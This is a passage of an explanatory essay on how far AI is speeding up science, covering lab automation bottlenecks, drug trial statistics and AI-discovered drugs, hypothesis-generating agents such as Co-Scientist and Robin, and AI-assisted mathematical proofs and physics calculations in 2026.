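Automated laboratories work best when every sample behaves alike. Robots handle liquids fairly easily, but powders are harder because they differ in density, hardness and how they flow. In 11 of A-Lab's 17 failures, the reaction was too slow. Chemists made two of the materials A-Lab had failed to make by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. This is routine work for a chemist, but it wasn't an option in A-Lab's algorithm.

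James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the experiments robots can do are still limited, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Larger and more complex experiments are also harder to simulate, because there is little data to train the models on. These limits help explain why many scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

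Even perfect robots would have to wait for living things to grow and materials to age. A mouse lives for two or three years, so a study of its whole life takes at least that long, however many mice a laboratory studies at once.

Instruments can be scarce too. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some reactions stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. The shortage is far more severe in particle physics. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider take years to build and that researchers already compete for time on them. Generating more hypotheses would only lengthen the wait to use these facilities.

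Zou also notes that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, but the hardware for Liu and colleagues' water-testing robot, which does only routine tests, cost about $10,000. Robots don't make materials cheaper, though. Smith and colleagues report that in automated laboratories, ingredients and disposable supplies cost more than staff, so doing three times as many experiments could nearly triple the bill. Choosing the right experiments therefore becomes more valuable as robots spread. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Tomašev and colleagues cite human genome sequencing, which has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude.

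Large engineered prototypes are the hardest to speed up. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* uses commercial aircraft as an example. AI can help design a better wing, but a manufacturer still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and set up production, and airlines have to replace their fleets. Duraisamy guesses that AI can address about 30% of what slows aviation down. If so, by Amdahl's law, even perfect AI would make progress in aviation only about 1.4 times as fast.

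The 30% is a rough guess, and Duraisamy acknowledges that the shares could change as AI improves. For example, simulations that regulators trusted could replace some of the physical tests. But even if AI did its 30% instantly and halved the time everything else takes, the overall speedup would be only 2.9 times.

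## Biology and medicine: from hypothesis to treatment

New drugs have to pass years of physical tests before anyone can use them, and most fail. AI can therefore help by getting each drug through the tests sooner or by reducing the number that fail.

### From hypothesis to approved drug

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. A project to treat it might start with the hypothesis that a particular protein drives the scarring. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks the protein, and biologists test it in cells and animals. This work ends with a preclinical candidate, the molecule that goes on to formal safety studies and then trials in people. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that develops drugs with AI, says reaching that point traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years.

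Phase I trials test safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in hundreds or thousands of patients. BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade association, studied how drugs fared between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Average duration | Share that pass | Remaining from 1,000 drugs |
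|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | 520 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | 150 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | 87 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | 79 |

A drug that succeeds spends 10.5 years in trials and review, and 92% of drugs that enter trials never reach patients. Phase II eliminates the largest share because it is usually the first time a drug has to work in sick people instead of cells or mice.

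Neither number has improved much since. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the overall success rate for 2014 to 2023 at 6.7%. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025.

### How Co-Scientist and Robin work

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that generate medical hypotheses. Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on Google's Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how they work together:

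1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent divides up the work.
2. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another groups similar ones, so that the search covers more ground.
3. A reviewer agent looks for errors and checks whether each hypothesis is new.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates, and picks a winner each time.
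5. Another agent combines and refines the best hypotheses, which then go through the same process. The last agent looks for patterns in the criticism, passes them on to the others and writes a proposal for the scientist.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

After the debate, A's rating rises by K(1 − P) if it wins and falls by KP if it loses, where P is A's expected chance of winning and K sets the step size. If A is rated 1,200 and B is rated 1,400, P is 24%. With K set to 32, A gains about 24 points if it wins. It would gain fewer if it were the favourite. These ratings let the system rank many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

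A high rating reflects a language model's judgment and doesn't establish that a hypothesis is true. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) report two checks in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*. On difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct. On 11 open research goals, experts preferred Co-Scientist's proposals to those of other models. Both results are encouraging, but the experts could judge only how promising the proposals looked.

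Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiment. It combines three agents: Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates candidate drugs and Finch analyses data.

### What they found

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible blindness. After reviewing the literature, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear more debris from the light-sensing cells. It selected candidate drugs, and FutureHouse staff tested ten of them. Finch analyzed the results and found that one drug, Y-27632, made the cells take up more material.

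Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on. One of them makes a pump that removes fats from these cells, which suggested how the drug might help. Robin also used the first results to choose more drugs to test. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma. The project took 2.5 months, from the idea for Robin to submitting the paper.

The published version adds another candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Ghareeb (2026) writes in *Robin* that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism for the disease. Ripasudil is a less surprising idea. Robin's developers accept in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that it isn't a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo. One of them mentions people calling it obvious in retrospect.

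Co-Scientist's three main tests had different aims:

| System and problem | Who set the question | Who did the laboratory work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin: macular degeneration | FutureHouse | FutureHouse staff | Drugs increased debris uptake in retinal cells |
| Co-Scientist: acute myeloid leukaemia | Google and partners | Google's partners | 3 of 5 drugs killed leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: liver fibrosis | Academic researchers working with Google | The same researchers | 2 of 3 treatments reduced scarring in miniature livers |
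| Co-Scientist: gene transfer in bacteria | Imperial College London | Imperial, before the AI test | Hypothesis matched an unpublished finding |

In the two drug tests, experts picked the five leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30 proposals and the three liver treatments from its top 15, according to *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*. The success rates therefore reflect the experts' judgment as well as the quality of Co-Scientist's proposals. The liver researchers had also narrowed the question to chemical changes that control gene activity, though PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* quotes them as saying they used only a single prompt.

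The bacterial test is better evidence that Co-Scientist can produce a new idea. The Imperial group studied stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, and wanted to know how the same ones had reached so many species. Co-Scientist proposed that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, each of which can infect different bacteria. The group had already confirmed this in experiments but hadn't published it. Unlike scientists choosing a new project, however, the researchers knew that their question had a good answer. Without their experiments, Co-Scientist's proposal would have been one of many plausible hypotheses.

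In a comment on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a reader suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones to find out whether the rankings help. If both groups succeed equally often, the ranking adds nothing. This test will matter more as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows.

All the treatment results come from cells or miniature organs in a dish. According to Nature Asia, the leukaemia drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing. Researchers can often skip some safety tests for a drug that doctors already prescribe, but they still have to show in patients that it works for the new disease.

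### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib has gone much further. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis by blocking the protein TNIK. Insilico used AI to pick TNIK as the target, based on data from scarred tissue, the literature and patents, and then used a generative model to design the molecule. The dates below come from the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), and from two earlier accounts, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* and *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*.

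| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies TNIK | End of 2019 |
| Preclinical candidate | About 18 months after target discovery |
| Phase IIa trial | April 2023 to August 2024 |
| Phase III launch | July 2026 |
| Last patient joins phase III | November 2028 (planned) |
| First phase III results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) |

The phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The trial also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports an average gain of 98.4 mL at the highest once-daily dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and a loss of 20.3 mL with the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

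The difference is about 119 mL, but each group had only about 18 patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −10 to +250 mL, which just includes zero. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that rentosertib works. The phase III trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and that duration is better suited to a disease that progresses over years.

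Insilico says it usually reaches a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years conventionally, and has to make only 60 to 200 molecules per project. The comparison is the company's own, and such comparisons can leave out work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics of an earlier demonstration, with a protein called DDR1, complained that its widely quoted timeline excluded the time needed to develop the model.

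If Insilico's figures are right, AI saved 1 to 2.5 years on rentosertib. The drug would take about 10.75 years from target to approval instead of 11.75 to 13.25, making the whole project 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the drug company Takeda. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

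In a phase III trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on a rival pill, deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Both pills block the same protein, so zasocitinib is a better molecule for a known target. How much credit AI deserves is also debatable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

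Other drugs have failed. One from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS didn't get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed.

Jayatunga and colleagues studied the drugs of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs passed phase I and 4 of 10 passed phase II. The phase I success rate, 87.5%, is well above BIO's 52%. The phase II rate is very uncertain, because with only ten drugs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. In newer data, IQVIA (2026) found that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a phase I success rate of 75%, higher than that of similar companies'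 other drugs.

AI may be improving phase I results, because models can select molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates well. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by drug discovery researcher Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI projects involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would match AI-discovered drugs with conventionally discovered drugs for the same targets.

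### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Drug trials and review take an average of 10.5 years, according to BIO. If discovery takes another five years, the total is 15.5 years. Using AI to halve the discovery phase would reduce the total to 13 years, and even instant discovery would leave 10.5.

The next table compares this with the effect of raising success rates, using BIO's figures for everything else.

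| Change | Years per drug | Approvals per 1,000 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 79 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 9.5 | 79 |
| Discovery is instant | 7 | 79 |
| Phase I success rises to 87.5% | 12 | 132 |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 12 | 157 |

Faster discovery brings each drug forward by a few years, which matters a great deal to people who are ill now. But if companies can afford only a fixed number of trials, it doesn't increase the number of new drugs per year. Doubling the phase II success rate would double that number, provided companies could pay to put twice as many drugs through phase III.

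The phase I row assumes that the additional drugs succeed in phase II as often as the others. Even then, 622 drugs would fail in phase II instead of 370, so the gain would bring many more expensive failures. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, describes a study with Bender and others that modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates. Improving clinical success, especially around phase II, had the greatest effect. Yet much AI work concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful.

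Making better molecules won't help if the target has little to do with the disease. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, argues that biologists still understand too little about disease for AI to find most cures in existing data. According to Shaywitz's summary of her essay, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. Robin and Co-Scientist look for new mechanisms, but they start from the published literature, so they share its gaps. Koller thinks researchers need to measure much more human biology, and AI can then help them interpret the results.

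AI could also improve the success rate by rejecting bad candidates before trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success* describes companies that simulate trials for this purpose. It cites a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy, whose failure in a late-stage trial in 2026 erased $30 billion of the company's market value.

Of the 520 drugs that enter phase II, 150 would pass and 370 would fail. A model that rejected half of the failures and a tenth of the successes before the trials would leave 185 failures and 135 successes. The success rate would rise from 29% to 42%, but 15 fewer drugs would succeed. If the 200 freed places went to other candidates from an equally good pool, screened by the same model, phase II would produce 219 successes instead of 150.

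### Blekhman's objection

Blekhman, a biologist, argues that AI helps with reading, hypotheses and analysis, but that other steps determine how long biomedical research takes. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Researchers need approval to work with people, animals or dangerous microbes, and legal agreements to share data. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and recruiting patients or revising a paper for peer review can take years. Blekhman points out that if literature review and hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

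Insilico plans to recruit patients for its rentosertib trial at about 50 sites, an average of six or seven per site. It expects recruitment to take over two years, more than twice as long as treating any one patient. Across the industry, the median time to fill a trial rose above 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026).

However, the 5% is a share of calendar time. As with the battery researcher, AI could save a much larger share of a biologist's working hours, which would let the biologist take on more projects without making any of them much shorter.

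Blekhman's best example is Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Much of the speed comes from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby. Blekhman's conclusion that the speedup didn't come from AI gives AI too little credit. Suppose design and testing each used to take four weeks. Cutting either to one day shortens the cycle from 56 days to 29, while cutting both shortens it to two, so fast AI design makes a fast laboratory a better investment.

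Using AI to do paperwork faster can't remove every administrative delay. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) reports that about 19% of applications to the UK's main research funder succeed. If AI let everyone apply twice as often and the budget stayed the same, the success rate would fall to about 9.5% and reviewers would have twice as much to read. Blekhman therefore wants institutions to change, for example by funding proposals within four weeks.

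### Ways to shorten the trials

Companies can save time by testing more drugs in parallel. At the 7.9% success rate BIO reports, ten unrelated drugs for the same disease have a 56% chance of producing at least one approval, and testing them together takes little longer than testing one. AI could supply the ten candidates cheaply, but the trials would still need funding and patients. Sharing a placebo group reduces both the cost and the number of patients needed. Five separate trials with 100 patients per group need 1,000 patients, while one trial of five drugs with a shared placebo group needs 600.

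Better markers of a drug's effect could reduce both the length and the size of a trial. If a blood test at 12 weeks reliably predicted lung function at 52 weeks, phase III of rentosertib could finish nine months sooner. A marker that identifies the patients likely to respond could save even more time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ, a trial needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

patients per group, where σ is the standard deviation between patients. In rentosertib's phase IIa trial, σ was about 190 mL, so detecting a true effect of 119 mL would take about 40 patients per group. Now suppose that the drug improves lung function by 238 mL in half of patients and does nothing for the rest. A trial limited to those who respond would need only about 10 per group. Doctors would have to screen about 20 people to find each 10, but that is still half as many as before. Regulators might want a larger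 trial anyway, to detect rare side effects.

Markers are hard to validate. Shaywitz, who worked on them at the drug company Merck, recalls that a company needed a lot of evidence before it would drop a drug because of a marker. Persuading a regulator to accept a marker in place of the real outcome is even harder. Researchers first have to measure both in many patients and wait for the disease to run its course, and AI can't speed that up. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, so Shaywitz suggests that public funders, disease foundations and groups of companies share the cost.

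Faster regulatory review alone would save little time. Insilico expects to apply for approval of rentosertib in March 2030 and get it in September, so an instant decision would bring the drug forward by six months. Regulators have more influence over the earlier stages, because they decide how much evidence a company needs and which trials can overlap. Almost two years passed between the last follow-up visit in rentosertib's phase IIa trial and the launch of phase III. The IQVIA Institute found that gaps between trials grew by three months across the industry. Developers of covid vaccines avoided most of these gaps by starting large trials before earlier ones had finished. But they had government money to cover the risk of failure and a huge number of willing volunteers, which few companies developing a drug for a rare lung disease have.

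## Mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematicians establish a theorem by proving it, which requires no patients, animals or instruments, and a computer can often check the proof within hours. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so an AI system can make thousands of them. Mathematicians have also written down long lists of precise open questions, which gave AI developers plenty of problems to try. These conditions explain much of why AI has changed mathematics sooner than biology, where a good hypothesis may go untested for years.

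Theoretical physicists share some of these advantages. Their calculations need no laboratory, but only experiments can show whether the assumptions behind a calculation describe nature.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. The one that checked the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is called Lean. In simplified form, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

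1. Let a and b be even. By the definition of "even", a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n.
2. By substitution, a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. Since m + n is a whole number, a + b is even by definition.

Lean's core program, the kernel, applies the rule named on each line and compares the result with what the author wrote. If line 3 ended in 2(m + n + 1), the kernel would reject it, because that expands to 2m + 2n + 2. Authors can also cite any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, without proving it again.

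An AI agent that makes mistakes can still be useful for writing proofs if each step is checked immediately. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will usually make at least one mistake in a 100-step proof. But if a checker rejects each wrong step at once and the agent tries again, completing all 100 steps takes only about 101 attempts on average. The agent still has to find steps that lead to the theorem, since a step can be valid without helping to prove it.

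The proof checker's results can also provide the feedback for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of steps found in accepted proofs. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the checker can identify it. An expert who spent an hour reading each attempt would need about half a year of full-time work to read them all.

However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalises it but leaves out "even", an AI can disprove the formal version with the number 11, and Lean will accept the disproof.

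### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, about 37.6 billion of the numbers below a trillion are prime, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. It gives similarly tight limits for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

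Anthropic reports that an early attempt by an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, released with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

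No referee could read 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof after four checks:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
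3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

A dishonest or careless author could also include an unproved assumption. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. By comparison, Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify in the 1990s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*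 (2026).

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks, which also confirmed that the code proves a more general version of the hypothesis. A 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the original, followed on 25 November and also passed.

### Counterexamples, old proofs and a batch of 372 results

The next famous result, a much shorter one, concerns the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For instance, a rotation of ordinary space keeps its axis in place. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted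 a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator without one. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

AI can also verify old results. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. It added no new theorem, but mathematicians no longer have to trust that the few experts who knew the whole argument had missed nothing serious.

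The largest batch of new results came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released 372 results. By OpenAI's count, 63% of these solve the problem fully and another 27% solve special cases. Within days, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Lean certificates cover 42% of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, so a certified proof may not solve the problem OpenAI posed.

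Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If that figure covers only the successful attempts, and each failed attempt cost as much, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even the higher figure is low compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

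Thirty-two solutions in six months is a rate of 64 a year, or 16 times the record for a single year. The average is a better baseline than the best year. There were at most 31 solutions in the 34 years to 2025, or about 0.9 a year, so the recent rate is at least 70 times the average.

Neither number measures how much faster the same people would get results on the same budget, because AI companies spent large sums on some of these problems. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel puts the cost of one, a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, at $15 million. The pace also can't last, because famous problems accumulated over decades and mathematicians can solve each one only once. At 64 a year, the remaining 68 would be gone in just over a year.

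The top 100 isn't typical of mathematics either. OpenAI's model made publishable progress on only 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried. A problem becomes famous partly because someone managed to state it clearly. The count leaves out much of mathematical work, such as finding good definitions, connecting fields and explaining results.

Mentions also measure fame more than importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead, using language models to compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, so the surge doesn't depend on the choice of ranking. But ProofAtlas lists 243 of the 500 as open with some cases solved, and a count of finished problems omits this partial progress.

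djbinder found no support for a common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need only a clever search for one object. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. They made up 21% of OpenAI's batch.

### Nine loops

Particle physicists use scattering amplitudes to predict what happens when particles collide. They calculate an amplitude as a series of corrections called loops, and each additional loop takes far more computation. They often develop their methods in a simplified theory known as planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills.

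In August 2026, von Hippel, who used to work in this field, posted a challenge in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4 gravitons, 2026) to complete one of several outstanding calculations with the computing power an academic can afford. One was the amplitude for six particles at nine loops, where the record was eight. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that a calculation seemed a better test than a theorem because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it, while the difficulty of a computation seemed more certain.

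Two Anthropic physicists met the challenge within about a month. They had Claude use the bootstrap, a method that starts from a general form for the answer and eliminates whatever violates the constraints it must satisfy. As a toy example, suppose the answer must have the form ax² + bxy + cy². If swapping x and y must not change it, then a = c. If it must also be zero when x = y, then b = −2a, which leaves a(x − y)². A known value, say 4 at x = 3 and y = 1, then gives a = 1.

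According to 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a Chinese press report, physicists used a publicly available Claude model to calculate a scattering amplitude at nine loops. They gave it a one-sentence prompt, and after that only asked for progress reports every few hours. The model worked for several days and did the calculation by two independent routes, each of which cost $1,000 to $2,000. The answer has more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and the two routes agreed on every coefficient. Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory, whose group held the record, verified the result.

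Dixon's group went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, an average of 2.4 years per loop, and Claude took days to reach the ninth. But most of those years went into developing the method that Claude followed. 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026) describes the method as a clear but difficult recipe, refined over several papers. Another group got most of the nine-loop result around the same time with much less help from AI. So Claude saved a great deal of skilled labour, but physicists might have had the answer almost as soon without it.

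The calculation also didn't overcome the obstacle von Hippel had expected, because nine loops turned out to need neither a supercomputer nor a new technique. At least 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model.

### Problems that suit the model

Other physicists report similar gains on well-defined calculations. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, who collected 50 unpublished results that would each take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. Raju's team investigated the rest and found that most of the errors were in the human answers and that the model had solved 49 of the 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3. About one in ten of the expert solutions had been wrong, so AI could also be valuable for checking published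 theory. Andreas Karch, who had contributed one of the faulty solutions, now has the model examine one of his old papers a day and says it almost always finds something to comment on.

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, has tried using AI for whole projects. In *Vibe physics* (March 2026), he reported finishing a paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year. That is about 26 times faster, but it is only one project, and the year is an estimate. Claude went through more than 110 drafts and was sloppy enough that Schwartz found expert knowledge essential for catching its mistakes. A blog post in reply, *AI and practice of theoretical physics* (2026), objected that the tools work best in well-explored areas. A colleague of the blogger had found them much less effective on little-studied problems in higher dimensions.

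Schwartz then let Claude look for problems that suit it, instead of choosing them first (*Claude-shaped science*, 2026). This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of the results were correct but unremarkable to specialists, so Schwartz had to bring in experts from each field to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about.

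Claude did the calculations correctly, but the output had little value until someone with research taste chose the question. This limit differs from the ones in laboratory science, and counting correct results would not have revealed it.

### Can AI be original?

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that language models resemble excellent students, who answer the questions they are given, more than great scientists, who question what everyone else takes for granted. The argument is strong because models learn from existing text, and training rewards answers that a grader can already recognise as right. A grader working from the accepted physics would not have rewarded Einstein for giving up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. On this view, even the Riemann proof is an answer to a given question, because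 Riemann posed the problem in 1859 and Lean checked the proof.

Here is where the questions and methods came from in four of the 2026 results:

| Result | Who posed the question | Where the method came from |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge and Claude |
| Invariant subspace problem | Mathematicians, decades ago | An internal Anthropic model |
| OpenAI's 372 results | Mathematicians; OpenAI chose the list | OpenAI's model |
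| Nine-loop amplitude | Physicists in the field | Published papers |

Wolf's argument no longer holds for proving theorems. Early successes were often closer to retrieval. Scientific American reports that Gemini "solved" one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by finding a remark in a 1981 paper whose author hadn't noticed the connection. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to find. AI proofs may still combine known ideas, but so do most human proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used this trick and two papers that built on it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative.

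There is less evidence about whether AI can form conjectures. In statistical physics, Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Francesco Zamponi had calculated two numbers a decade earlier and noticed that they seemed to add up to exactly 1. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* reports that Claude reproduced the numbers and then found an essentially correct route to a proof, with minor errors. The conjecture itself came from the physicists. Disproofs are a partial exception, because a model that disproves a conjecture contradicts what somebody believed. But a prompt that asks for a proof or a disproof already raises both possibilities.

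Building theory means creating concepts that other people go on to use, so a new theory takes time to judge. Early signs suggest that AI results contain reusable ideas. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that after one result in the summer, related techniques solved other important problems within days. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect the Riemann proof to contain new ideas that mathematicians will want to explain. It won't be clear for years whether any of these ideas becomes a new framework, as calculus did.

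Wolf's argument is strongest for the choice of problems. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, argues that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain how electrons behave in the fractional quantum Hall effect. No computer could do the direct calculation, so he guessed a formula with the right symmetries, and it was correct. Von Hippel makes the related point that progress in quantum gravity depends on which uncomfortable assumptions physicists will accept. A proof checker can't grade these choices, so the training that worked so well for proofs doesn't carry over easily.

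A fair test would have models publish their own conjectures and research programmes, without a person selecting the good ones, and then count those that specialists took up. Schwartz's first attempts in other fields came close to this, and the specialists were mostly unimpressed. But those attempts used 2026 models in a narrow area of calculation, so they are weak evidence of what later models will do.

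### Understanding what AI has proved

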